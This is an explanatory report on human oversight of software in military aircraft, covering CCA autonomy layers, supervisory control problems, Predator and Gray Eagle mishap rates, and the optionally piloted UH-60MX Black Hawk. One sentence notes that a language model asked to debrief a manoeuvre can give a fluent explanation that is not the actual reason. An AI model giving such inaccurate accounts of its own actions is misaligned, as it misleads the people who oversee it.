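# Human pilots and AI intermediaries in optionally piloted and uncrewed military aircraft

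## How control of an aircraft is divided between people and software

Military aircraft no longer divide clearly into piloted and unpiloted types. An optionally piloted aircraft can fly with or without a crew aboard. An uncrewed aircraft never carries anyone, and either a person on the ground flies it by radio or its own software flies it. Even in an ordinary fighter with a pilot aboard, software may take control for a few seconds to prevent a crash.

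In many of these aircraft, a program sits between the person in charge and the flight controls. It turns the person's instructions into flight or mission actions, or overrides them. This report calls such a program an "AI intermediary", whether engineers wrote its rules by hand or trained it. Who can command, override or stop the aircraft depends on where the program sits and on what the person can see and do from their seat. Most of the public evidence is American because the United States has published the most about its programmes and accidents.

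### From an instruction to a control surface

NAVAIR (2026), the US Navy's aviation command, describes a Navy demonstration in which Hivemind, a program from the company Shield AI, flew two BQM-177A target drones. A virtual F/A-18 fighter acted as mission lead and directed the drones to defend designated patrol locations. When two simulated adversaries moved towards those locations, the drones responded as directed.

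The pilot's instruction contains little more than a place and a purpose. Mission autonomy software determines the route, the height, the search pattern, where to point the sensors, and what to do when they detect something. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the US Air Force unit working out how to use such aircraft, calls this software "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) are the Air Force's uncrewed jets meant to fly missions with crewed fighters. The human pilot can still intervene, but only by sending another task. According to FlightGlobal (2026), the first CCAs will receive tasks from pilots flying their own aircraft and send sensor data back to those pilots.

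Flight autonomy, the level below that, handles takeoff, navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter programmes, says it is closely tied to the safety-critical software, "the basic things that make sure that the aircraft flies and it's safe". If the mission software specifies a leg to the search area, flight autonomy works out a path the aircraft can safely fly. A person usually needs a ground station to intervene at this level. In a February 2026 flight of the YFQ-42A, one of the two CCA designs, a ground console switched the autonomy mode on and a human operator then transmitted commands to the aircraft, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight*.

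The autopilot has the narrower job of holding a heading, an altitude and a speed, whatever the purpose of the flight. A pilot aboard can disconnect it with a button. The flight control system consists of the computers and actuators that move the control surfaces many times a second to keep the aircraft stable. Nobody supervises the individual movements, and no pilot could make them by hand in a fighter like the F-16, which its designers deliberately made aerodynamically unstable.

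Real aircraft do not always keep these four layers apart. The Air Force's standard for uncrewed jets, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, separates only mission autonomy from flight autonomy, which includes everything that keeps the aircraft in the air. This separation allows the mission software to be changed in mid-flight. On 24 February 2026 the other CCA design, Anduril's YFQ-44A, took off and flew itself to a designated point, ran a series of tests under Hivemind, switched to Anduril's Lattice software, repeated the tests and landed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. The Air Force now buys the aircraft and the mission software separately. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists two aircraft makers and a pool of six companies for the mission software.

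This division is attractive because a vendor can update tactics without having to show again that the aircraft is safe to fly. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the project's public page, promises software swaps between aircraft "in hours rather than months", though a Shield AI manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that putting the company's Hivemind software on a new aircraft takes weeks. Either way, a supervising pilot who has learned how the mission software behaves may find that it behaves differently after an update, even though the aircraft looks and handles exactly as before.

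### Written rules and trained behaviour

Engineers can write control software by hand, as rules and equations, or they can let a learning algorithm adjust the program's parameters until its behaviour scores well, often over many simulated flights. Vendors use "AI" for both, so the label does not indicate which kind of software a product contains.

If hand-written software turns an aircraft left, an engineer can in principle find the rule that caused the turn. A trained network has parameters instead of such rules, so testers have to build confidence in it by observing how it behaves. The US military's directive on autonomy in weapons takes account of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a system must go through testing and evaluation again if its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning.

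Jensen wants his pilots to debrief the mission software after a sortie as they debrief each other, by asking a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) what the software did at a given moment and why. This capability is still in development, and a language model can give a fluent explanation that is not the actual reason for the manoeuvre.

### Five arrangements

The layers show where a person might step in, but whether they can in practice depends a good deal on where they are sitting. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

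| Arrangement | What the person sees | How quickly they can act | What happens if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot at the controls | The view outside, the instruments, the motion of the aircraft | About a second | The aircraft continues as last trimmed, towards whatever lies ahead |
| Pilot aboard supervising software | The same, plus a display of what the software is doing | Seconds: notice, understand, disengage | The software goes on flying |
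| Remote pilot flying by hand | A camera picture and instrument readings sent by radio | Reaction time plus the delay of the link, a second or more by satellite | The aircraft holds its last command or autopilot setting |
| Remote operator supervising | A map, the plan, status messages | Seconds to minutes, by sending a new command | The software completes the task |
| Pilot of another aircraft giving tasks | Symbols and sensor data on a cockpit display | Whenever their own flying allows | The uncrewed aircraft continues with its last task |

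Both remote arrangements, and control by a pilot in another aircraft, depend on a radio link. If this fails, the person cannot command the aircraft until the link is restored, and the aircraft can only follow its preloaded lost-link routine.

The move from flying by hand to supervising is partly a design choice. Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* reports that Tyler Gavin, chief engineer for Anduril's CCA family, said the company deliberately avoided putting "a stick and throttle in a box" and treating the jet as one more remotely piloted aircraft. This avoids the problem of steering through delayed video, but it also leaves the supervisor without a stick for taking manual control. A pilot assigning tasks from another cockpit has the most limited view of the uncrewed aircraft and must also fly their own, and the workload grows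 with each aircraft added.

### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. US policy uses the same phrases for categories of weapon, with narrower legal meanings, but the distinction applies to any action an aircraft takes. For example, the same aircraft can have a human on the loop for its route and in the loop for releasing a missile.

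If a person in the loop is distracted, the action does not happen, whereas with a person on the loop it goes ahead anyway. On-the-loop control is therefore limited by the supervisor's attention and speed, and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that highly autonomous systems typically run faster than people can react. As a remedy, the paper considers slowing the system or narrowing what it may do until a person can keep up, but in air combat that would remove much of the reason for having it.

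Requiring approval avoids the race, but it does not ensure that the person thinks about each request. Someone who has approved the last two hundred requests without incident may approve the next one without reading it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which is about people working with AI agents in general, points out that someone can keep reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details that need judgement.

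### Why supervision is hard

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system and monitors it instead of operating it by hand. Researchers still start from the account of its problems in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants but includes some examples from flight decks.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can specify and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. She cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. People may be even worse at taking over, because manual skill fades without use and they are out of practice when a fault demands something unusual. They also lack a picture of the situation. Plant operators who worked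 by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process, but someone who must act at once has only minimal information.

If engineers installed the computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Nobody can simply shut down an aircraft in flight, either. She held that failures that develop within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that if designers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system.

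Airliner research gives a recent example of lost awareness. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assessed the idea for EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, partly through simulator experiments. When a problem cut the rest period short, crews reported difficulty working together again, partly because the resting pilot had just woken and had gone so long without following the flight. The experiment had few participants, and the researchers had given them no set procedure for the handover briefing, so better procedures might help. A sleeping pilot is also more removed from the flight than one who is monitoring it. Still, EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that the arrangement was as safe as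 two-pilot operations, and it named fatigue, sleep inertia and the loss of cross-checks among the reasons.

Mode confusion is a different failure, in which an attentive pilot is wrong about what the automation is doing. In July 2013 the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, came in too high on the approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that began a climb, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That sequence put the autothrottle, which normally holds the airspeed, into a mode in which it did not move the levers. The pilot assumed that it was still controlling the airspeed. The aircraft slowed and struck the sea wall short of the runway, and three passengers died. Engineers had written every rule in that autothrottle by hand, so readable software does not by itself prevent mode confusion.

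Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine indicates instead of checking for oneself. In a simulator study that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, a warning display falsely indicated an engine fire while the other instruments showed no sign of one. Pilots shut the engine down anyway, and many later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. Mohrmann (2026) argues in *Solving the Brittleness Problem* that automation bias and the related problem of complacency have since become major barriers to safer flight decks. The bias matters most for in-the-loop arrangements, where the person's task is often to judge a recommendation from the software.

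Operators can also trust automation too little or too much. When early ground proximity warning systems sounded too many false alarms, some airline crews learned to disregard them, and so risked ignoring a real warning. Distrust can hurt performance even when the system stays on. Bainbridge mentions a study in which operators did worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. Too much trust leads people to give approvals without reading what they are approving. The goal is trust that matches how reliable the system is at each task, and Jensen's unit is trying to build it gradually. The unit treats the CCA software like a student pilot, and the software must first show that it can stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft.

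### What recent reviews add

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a literature review for the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, compares foundational work with research from 2013 to 2023. It distinguishes automation by who or what adjusts it. An ordinary autopilot stays at a fixed level until the pilot switches it, a design the review associates with higher risks of misuse, disuse and loss of skill. Letting the pilot choose among levels is more flexible but gives an overloaded pilot another task. Adaptive automation adjusts itself using heart, brain or eye measurements or the phase of flight. It takes on more work when the pilot is overloaded and hands work back when the pilot is idle.

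Handing work back to the operator during quiet periods addresses Bainbridge's concern about people becoming bored while monitoring automation. But a system that changes its own level of automation also creates more opportunities for mode confusion, so Vogl and colleagues emphasize handovers. They recommend clear signals of when and why control is moving, and ample warning before the automation gives up control. They based these design recommendations on other people's studies, and the automation cannot give ample warning of a sudden failure.

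Newer work on AI agents outside aviation reaches much the same conclusion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarizes the argument as "Oversight degrades the overseer". That may be too bleak as a general rule, because practice and simulator training, both of which Bainbridge recommended, can slow the decline. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) raises a different objection to the tradition, that the field treats variation in human performance as a liability for designers to control, even though few of the usual remedies would work without people's ability to adapt. Vogl and colleagues cite the Apollo 11 landing, where training and a manual override of the automation averted a potential disaster.

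The two positions are compatible. People are poor at watching for rare faults but can be very good at handling an unfamiliar situation if they have time to understand it. The presence of a person with an override is therefore weak evidence that an aircraft is safe. Assessing its safety requires knowing who holds authority over a given action, whether that person can use it in time, and what backs them up if they cannot. The backup may be a second pilot, a lost-link routine, or runtime assurance, in which a simpler, verified monitor takes over from a complex controller before the aircraft breaks a safety limit.

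## Predator and Gray Eagle: landing by remote pilot or by software

General Atomics developed both the Predator and the Gray Eagle, which look much alike. The US Air Force flew the Predator (MQ-1) and its larger successor, the Reaper (MQ-9), with trained pilots, who for many years landed them by hand from a ground control station. The Army equipped its version, the Gray Eagle (MQ-1C), with automatic take-off and landing and assigned enlisted soldiers to operate it. The operator orders a landing and watches the software carry it out.

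Two services bought closely related aircraft and operated them in opposite ways, but almost everything else differed too, so their accident records are poor evidence of whether software lands more safely than a remote pilot.

### Flying an approach through a camera

A remote pilot who moves the stick must wait for the video to show the result. Over a satellite link, the command and the returning video each travel up to geostationary orbit, about 35,800 km high, and back down. These four legs total about 143,000 km, which takes 0.48 seconds at the speed of light. Video compression, encryption and ground relays bring the total delay to a second or more.

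If the delay is 1.5 seconds, an aircraft approaching at 75 knots on a normal three-degree slope flies nearly 60 metres and sinks about 3 metres before the pilot sees the effect of a correction. Three metres is close to the height at which the pilot of a light aircraft starts raising the nose for touchdown. A pilot who sees no response tends to add a second correction. Both corrections then take effect, the nose moves too far, and the pilot reverses the correction, again too late. Engineers call these growing swings pilot-induced oscillation.

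The Air Force dealt with this by not using the satellite link for landings. A crew at the airfield handled take-off and landing over a direct radio link, which had a much shorter delay, and a distant crew flew the mission in between. Air Combat Command, which runs most of the Air Force's Reapers, notes that take-offs and landings used to require a specialised crew wherever the aircraft was going to land. The arrangement added two handovers to each flight, and at each one the crew taking over had to set its levers and switches to match what the aircraft was already doing.

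Even a handover between two consoles in the same control station can go wrong. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and colleagues, describes the 2006 crash in Arizona of a Predator B, the civil version of the Reaper. The displays failed, and the operators mishandled the transfer of control to the second console, where a lever was in the position that cut off the engine's fuel.

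Even when the control delay is short, the remote pilot sees only a narrow cone ahead through the nose camera. A pilot aboard can also see the ground moving past at the edge of vision, which helps in judging the last few metres. The remote pilot also cannot feel the aircraft sink or a gust push it sideways. Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, analysed 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents from US fiscal years 1997 to 2005 and found that 57% of those involving the crew fitted a pattern of errors in perceiving the environment. Such errors would be expected when pilots fly by camera, although the category covers the whole flight and not just the landing.

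In an automatic landing, steering does not depend on the radio link. The aircraft's own computers measure its position relative to the runway, compare that with a stored approach path and correct the difference many times a second. They run conventional control software that follows written rules. The operator still chooses the runway, checks the weather and can order another attempt, but a second's delay matters far less for these decisions than for steering.

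### How many accidents were human error?

Tvaryanas, an Air Force physician, had earlier led a larger study of 221 mishaps across the Air Force, Army, Navy and Marine Corps from 1994 to 2003. Aviation Today's *Learning from UAV Mishaps* (2005) reported that the study, then an Air Force report, found human factors in 133 of them, or 60.2%. A medical journal published the study in 2006. The sample included any mishap with more than $20,000 of damage, so it mixed total losses with fairly minor repairs.

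The researchers reclassified existing accident records with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts causes into four levels: what the operator did, the conditions the operator worked under, supervision, and the organisation above. A badly designed display or a thin training programme counts as a human factor, just as a clumsy landing does. This partly explains why other estimates from the period were so much lower, since an analyst looking for one main cause per accident will blame people less often than one who records every human contribution. The Defense Department's 2003 reliability study gave 17%, and others ranged from 34% to 51%.

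Leonik and his co-authors reviewed the 30 Class A mishaps, the most serious category, that Air Force Predators had suffered by the end of fiscal 2006, and found that both rates and causes had changed substantially. Robert Nullmeyer, a research psychologist assisting the Air Force Research Laboratory, told a conference that equipment problems were the leading cause in the data for 1997 to 2006, but that human error accounted for 83% of more recent mishaps, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He cited gaps in skill and knowledge, attention fixed on one thing, and poor crew coordination. Automatic landing would help with some of these problems, but it would do little for a crew that misunderstands an engine fault at 15,000 feet. None of these percentages separates the errors that automatic landing could prevent from those it could not.

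### The Pentagon's complaint

At his last meeting with reporters, on 27 April 2009, John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing head of acquisition, criticised the Air Force for leaving automatic landing out of its Predator budget. According to Stars and Stripes, he said the Air Force had lost far more drones than the Army, partly because the Army's could land themselves. The Register (2009) thought his criticism was as much about people as software, since the Air Force insisted on fully qualified pilots while the Army did better with cheaply trained operators and a good autopilot.

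News outlets disagreed about Young's numbers, and his staff issued corrections. *Young Slams AF Over UAVs* (2009) gives the corrected version, in which the Air Force had bought 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 of them, the famous "third of the fleet", in Class A mishaps. The same article reports that Young attributed a third of the losses to ground-control problems, while Defense Daily quoted him as saying that automatic landing could probably have avoided a sixth. A sixth of 65 is about 11 aircraft, so by his estimate more than 50 would have crashed anyway.

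In the Air Force's defense, Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out that the service was keeping 35 Predator and Reaper patrols in the air at once over Iraq and Afghanistan, at the Pentagon's urging, while the Army's counterpart to the Predator was still years from being ready. The second point weakens the comparison more, because in 2009 the Gray Eagle, then called the Sky Warrior, had hardly any record to compare, and Young's Army evidence came largely from other aircraft.

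One of those was the Shadow, a much smaller drone. *Human Factors in U.S. Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Accidents* (2006) lists its cost as about $325,000, so destroying one did not cause enough damage to reach the Class A threshold, which was still $1 million in 2009. Anyone comparing the services by Class A mishaps would have missed many Army crashes.

An Air Force colonel named Montgomery offered a weaker defence, telling reporters that it was unfair to call the Predator's accident record high because a small fleet was flying about 150,000 hours a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Heavy flying can explain a large number of crashes, but not a high rate per flight hour, and the rate he gave, 6.6 accidents per 100,000 hours, was high for a military aircraft. His better argument was that the rate was falling faster than the F-16's had at the same stage.

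### What the later rates show

The Gray Eagle lands automatically, but its record appears worse in published figures than that of the hand-landed Reaper. Automatic landing is therefore unlikely to be the main difference between the fleets.

Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018) reported that in fiscal 2017, before the Reaper had automatic landing, it had four Class A mishaps in a record 292,000 hours. That is 1.4 per 100,000 hours. For the Gray Eagle, the U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center's *FY24 Aviation Annual Assessment* (2025) gives one Class A mishap in 64,516 hours in fiscal 2024, a rate of 1.55 per 100,000 hours, but a five-year average of 6.03. The table adds the Air Force's combined rates for all its uncrewed aircraft in 2011, from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*, and in 2023,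 from Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024).

| Fleet and period | Usual landing method | Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator, about 2009 | By hand | 6.6 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| All Air Force uncrewed aircraft, fiscal 2011 | Mostly by hand | 3.8 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Reaper, fiscal 2017 | By hand | 1.4 | Air Force Times |
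| All Air Force uncrewed aircraft, fiscal 2023 | Mixed | 2.91 | Air Force Times |
| Gray Eagle, five-year average | By software | 6.03 | U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center |
| Gray Eagle, fiscal 2024 | By software | 1.55 | U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center |

The numbers of accidents are too small to show that pilots land more safely than software, either. If the Gray Eagle's true rate were still 6.03, chance alone would produce a year with one Class A mishap or none about one time in ten, so the good result for 2024 may be luck. The rate can also change sharply with one accident. In the next entry in the Army's table, a single mishap in the first weeks of fiscal 2025 put it at 10.19. The Reaper's fiscal 2017 figure is also from its best year. The Air Force's combined rate, which stayed at or below 3.58 from fiscal 2016 to 2023, is a fairer match for the Army's average.

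The damage threshold for a Class A mishap has also risen from $1 million to $2.5 million, so a repair bill that counted against the Predator in 2009 might not count against a Gray Eagle today. All the rates exclude aircraft shot down by an enemy, but some recent totals include them. Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet*, for example, combines combat losses with accidents in its figure of at least 35 Reapers lost over the last few years.

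Comparing the Air Force's Predator and Reaper gives some idea of how much the aircraft itself matters. The service flew both from similar control stations, and its pilots landed both by hand, but by the early 2010s the Predator had a lifetime mishap rate of 7.58 and the Reaper 4.58. Cutting the Predator's rate by Young's sixth would have left it at about 6.3, still well above the Reaper's. The Reaper has more backup systems, and the Air Force had learned a lot by the time it arrived. Air Force Times found that each of the service's large drones started with a high mishap rate, which fell sharply as crews gained experience.

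The Global Hawk, a large high-altitude drone that takes off and lands automatically, is the best case for software in these figures. It had only one Class A mishap between fiscal 2012 and 2017. But it is also far more expensive, flies high above most weather, and usually operates from long, well-equipped runways.

### Errors that come with the software

Automatic landing prevents late corrections and misjudged flares by a pilot, but it also means that an aircraft can carry out a mistake in its plan with no one at the controls. In December 1999 a Global Hawk landed normally at Edwards Air Force Base in California, then accelerated when it should have been taxiing slowly, left the pavement and collapsed its nose gear. Planning software had generated a mission plan with a taxi speed of 155 knots, which no pilot steering by hand would have attempted.

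Human error also persisted in the Army's fleets. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* attributes 40% of Shadow mishaps in fiscal 2019 to 2021 to human error, up from 17% in the previous three years, while the Shadow was flying fewer hours. The Shadow also lands automatically. The loss of practice that Bainbridge warned about is a plausible explanation, but the percentage would also rise if equipment failures fell.

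The Gray Eagle's record supports the claim that a fleet of armed aircraft this size can fly tens of thousands of hours a year without trained pilots landing them by hand. An army short of pilots may want the software for that reason alone, even if the crash rate is no better.

### Automatic landing comes to the Reaper

Malenic reported in *Air Force Defends Against Criticism On Drone Losses* that, after Young's criticism, the Air Force said it would eventually add automatic landing to its large drones. Nine years later, in September 2018, General Atomics announced the first automatic landing of an Air Force Reaper (ASDNews, *USAF Completes 1st Auto-Land Using MQ-9 Block 5*, 2018). Operational test pilots first tried the system at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in February 2021. The pilot activates a pre-planned profile and monitors it, according to Rio Rosado's *556th TES successfully launch,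 land first Creech AFB ATLC test*.

In July 2021 a crew at Nellis Air Force Base taxied and launched a Reaper at Creech, 55.6 miles away, entirely by satellite. The software made the clearest difference to this kind of satellite control. Because the aircraft corrects its own approach, the satellite delay no longer rules out a landing. A distant crew can land a Reaper at an airfield with no control station or local crew, without first handing over control.

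General Atomics also used the software to widen the Reaper's limits. *GA-ASI Demos Automatic Takeoff and Landing Enhancements* (2020), a release carried by ASDNews, lists landings in stronger crosswinds and at higher weights. These capabilities are useful to a commander, but they may use up some of the safety margin that better landings provide.

Comparing Reapers before and after the change would be much better than comparing Predators with Gray Eagles, because it would involve only one aircraft and one service. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* reports that the Air Force last updated its public mishap data for the Reaper in fiscal 2021. Operational crews were just starting to use the system then. The combined figures show no obvious drop, and the 2.91 for fiscal 2023 was the highest since 2016. By 5 August 2025, the Air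 Force had logged three Class A mishaps among its uncrewed aircraft that year. Many such accidents have nothing to do with landing, including the loss in that article's title, which investigators traced to a mechanical failure, and those that begin with a lost link.

The Air Force still requires a crew to monitor each automatic landing. Its training unit now teaches students to use the software to take off and land by satellite. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* quotes an instructor squadron's director of operations describing the crews as new to launch and recovery. The Predator's pilots could see and feel too little when they landed by hand, but they did it regularly. A crew trained mainly on the automatic system would have the same poor view and less practice if it had to take over.

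## The optionally piloted Black Hawk

The UH-60 Black Hawk is the US Army's standard transport helicopter. It usually flies with two pilots and a crew chief, who looks after the cabin and the load, and it can carry about eleven soldiers. On 19 March 2026 the Army accepted an experimental version, the UH-60MX (also written H-60Mx), which can fly with the usual crew, a smaller one or nobody aboard. Its software can handle the whole flight, whereas the Reaper's took over only the landing, and the number of pilots aboard is a setting in the cockpit.

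The UH-60MX and the older test helicopter it copies have done well in demonstrations. But most of the accounts come from the manufacturer, Sikorsky, a Lockheed Martin company, and they describe flights that went as planned. They contain little about faults and even less about flying with one pilot, which may be harder to make safe than flying with none.

### From a removable kit to a rebuilt helicopter

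DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS) more than ten years ago. It wanted a removable kit that would do much of a crew member's work in existing aircraft. AIN's *Sikorsky Moves Phase 3 DARPA Cockpit Automation Program* (2017) reports that by early 2017 testers had installed and removed a kit without affecting the aircraft's airworthiness. DARPA hoped to try the system on up to seven more types of aeroplane and helicopter.

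Sikorsky's MATRIX software became the core of the programme. According to The War Zone's *Army Chopper Pilots Fly With Digital Co-Pilot That Could Revolutionize Flight*, the software drew partly on Lockheed Martin's work on the K-MAX, a cargo helicopter that the Marines flew without pilots in Afghanistan. For the Black Hawk, DARPA wanted to connect the software to "all the circuit breakers and switches and instruments", its programme manager said in I-Connect007's *U.S. Army Tests DARPA Autonomous Flight System, Pursuing Integration with Black Hawk*. These connections let the software read the same warnings as a pilot and carry out the same emergency procedures.

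The kit is also much harder to remove because engineers had to replace the UH-60MX's mechanical controls with electronic ones before Sikorsky could add MATRIX. DARPA's $6 million contract in 2024 paid for adding and testing the autonomy system, according to DefenseScoop's *Army receives first optionally-piloted Black Hawk helicopter*. The contract probably didn't cover the new controls, so it is a poor guide to the cost of converting an ordinary Black Hawk.

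Sikorsky did most of the earlier flying with a converted UH-60A, an older model. AIN's *Sikorsky Looks To Future with Matrix* (2022) reported that this helicopter flew for 30 minutes with nobody aboard at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, in February 2022. DARPA (2026) describes it as the first uninhabited Black Hawk flight and says the software handled everything from the pre-flight checks to the landing, including responses to simulated system failures. Simulating failures is a sensible way to test responses that engineers have prepared, but it reveals little about how the software would handle faults that nobody anticipated.

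Later demonstrations covered longer distances and involved more aircraft. In October 2024 Sikorsky controlled a Black Hawk from 300 miles away, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Army Receives DARPA's Optionally Piloted H-60Mx Black Hawk* (2026). By April 2026 two Black Hawks had flown autonomously side by side.

### Controls, sensors and the tablet

In an ordinary Black Hawk, rods and cranks connect the pilot's controls to hydraulic actuators that tilt the rotor blades. The stabilising computers can make quick corrections over only a small part of the controls' range, so the pilot can overpower a bad one. Fly-by-wire replaces the mechanical connection with sensors that measure how far the pilot has moved the stick and a computer that converts this into electrical commands to the actuators.

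Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Completes Integration of MATRIX Autonomy Suite* (2026) calls the UH-60MX the first "full authority" fly-by-wire Black Hawk in the Army's fleet. Full authority means that the computer can move the controls over their entire range, which it must do to fly the helicopter alone. A pilot who takes over from MATRIX still flies through computers, even with the autonomy software switched off, because fly-by-wire has replaced the control rods.

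Fly-by-wire is useful with a full crew too. A hovering helicopter drifts constantly, and the pilot corrects the drift with both hands and both feet. A fly-by-wire system can hold the helicopter in position while the pilot looks for overhead wires or talks on the radio.

MATRIX works one level above these controls. Its Autonomy Mission Manager turns a goal, such as a destination, into a route and flight commands. Sensors around the airframe supply data on the surroundings, according to FlightGlobal's *Sikorsky delivers first autonomous-capable H-60Mx Black Hawk to US Army*. The Army has not settled on the final sensors, and Brig. Gen. David Phillips said in Defense Daily's *Army's Work With H-60Mx Black Hawk To Inform Bringing Autonomy To MV-75* that it would use the UH-60MX to find the best sensor packages. Helicopter crews die in collisions with power lines because the wires are hard to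 see, and obstacle avoidance only works on wires that the sensors detect.

The operator uses a touchscreen tablet, aboard or on the ground. According to The War Zone's *Pilot-Optional UH-60 Black Hawk Put To The Test In U.S. Military Exercise*, the operator can start or shut down the helicopter with a button, plan a route, change it in flight, or send the aircraft to hover at a chosen point and height. The operator cannot steer by hand with the tablet. The helicopter does not need constant contact, and different operators can command it at different stages of a mission.

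A switch in the cockpit sets the number of pilots to two, one or zero. Before the 2022 flight, a Sikorsky pilot turned it from two to zero, got out and walked away across the runway, according to Lockheed Martin's *MATRIX Technology*. The helicopter then ran its checklist, started its engines and took off. The account does not explain how the one-pilot setting changes what the software may do without the pilot's approval.

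### How much of the software is machine-learned?

Neither Sikorsky nor the Army has given a figure in its 2026 announcements, which describe MATRIX in terms of sensors and algorithms and do not mention machine learning. MATRIX may therefore fly the aircraft entirely by hand-written rules, or it may use a trained network for some tasks, such as recognising a clear landing area in sensor data.

Slightly more is public about the software in a competing Army project. Near Earth Autonomy is converting the UH-60L, an older Black Hawk, and its partner Honeywell (2025) calls the software "deterministic". Such software always gives the same output for the same input, which makes tests repeatable. It could still include a trained network, because a network whose parameters no longer change can also be deterministic.

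What the MATRIX kit can do also varies with the mission, because outside companies can add their own programs. In April 2025 the company Rain added one for fighting wildfires. The War Zone reports that Rain's program found the fire with an infrared camera, worked out the approach, directed the helicopter along it and commanded the water release. An Army test of MATRIX alone would not show whether an added program recognises its target reliably.

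### One resupply flight with three crews

Suppose a Black Hawk has to take ammunition to an artillery battery 70 nautical miles away. On the way, the oil pressure in its main gearbox might fall, or someone might park a truck on the landing site. The Army is still developing its procedures for the UH-60MX, so the table is a reconstruction based on published descriptions of the controls and ordinary aviation practice.

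| Task | Two pilots | One pilot | Nobody aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the route | The crew, with help from the software | The pilot sets the goal and checks the software's route | A soldier sets the goal on a tablet and the software works out the route |
| Fly | Either pilot, or MATRIX under their supervision | Mostly MATRIX, with the pilot able to take over | MATRIX |
| Detect a fault | Both pilots, the crew chief and the warning systems | The pilot and the warning systems | The software, which can alert an operator if the link works |
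| Choose another landing site | The pilots, who may use the software's suggestion | The pilot, alone | The software within preset limits, or an operator with a link |
| Abort | Either pilot | The pilot, or the software if it can tell that the pilot is incapacitated | An operator with a link, otherwise the software's rules |

If the gearbox loses oil with two pilots aboard, one can fly while the other works through the checklist and looks for a field to land in. Each can hear the other's reasoning and object to it. A lone pilot can let MATRIX fly while dealing with the fault, which is an advantage over flying an ordinary Black Hawk alone. But there is nobody to question the pilot's diagnosis or ask whether the chosen field is in enemy hands.

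With nobody aboard, someone has to decide in advance what the helicopter should do. Landing immediately might give the ammunition to the enemy, while flying on might destroy the aircraft. A commander would probably want to make that choice during the flight, but can do so only if the radio link is working.

It is also unclear who would monitor the helicopter in flight. Ramsey Bentley of Sikorsky described one soldier loading the mission and sending the helicopter off, and another taking command when it arrives. He did not say who would supervise it in between. By contrast, the U.S. Army (2026) describes a crew supervising from a secure ground station. If several people can command the helicopter in turn, each needs to know when their authority to abort begins and ends. The Predator B crash in Arizona followed a botched transfer of control between consoles in the same room, and the Black Hawk's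 operators could be 70 miles apart.

### Northern Strike

The fullest public test so far took place in August 2025 at Northern Strike, a National Guard exercise in Michigan. Sikorsky brought the UH-60A demonstrator in partnership with DARPA and the Pentagon's Joint Personnel Recovery Agency. Most of the known details come from Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Soldier Becomes First To Plan And Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025). A National Guard sergeant first class who was not a pilot learned to use the tablet in less than an hour. He then planned and commanded missions that only test pilots and engineers had commanded before.

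From a Coast Guard boat on Lake Huron, the sergeant directed a supply flight to a location 70 nautical miles away. After soldiers unloaded the cargo, he sent the helicopter around an oval pattern over the lake, where soldiers aboard released loads by parachute in two drops from different heights.

The exercise also tested slung loads, which hang under the helicopter. The Black Hawk hovered while soldiers attached a 2,900-pound water trailer, and later completed six more hovering hook-ups to move launch tubes for HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. In a crewed helicopter, the pilot cannot see the load directly underneath, so a crew chief leans out and calls corrections. Bentley said pilots took years to develop the skill, and that ground crews had told Sikorsky the automated hover was steadier than a human pilot's.

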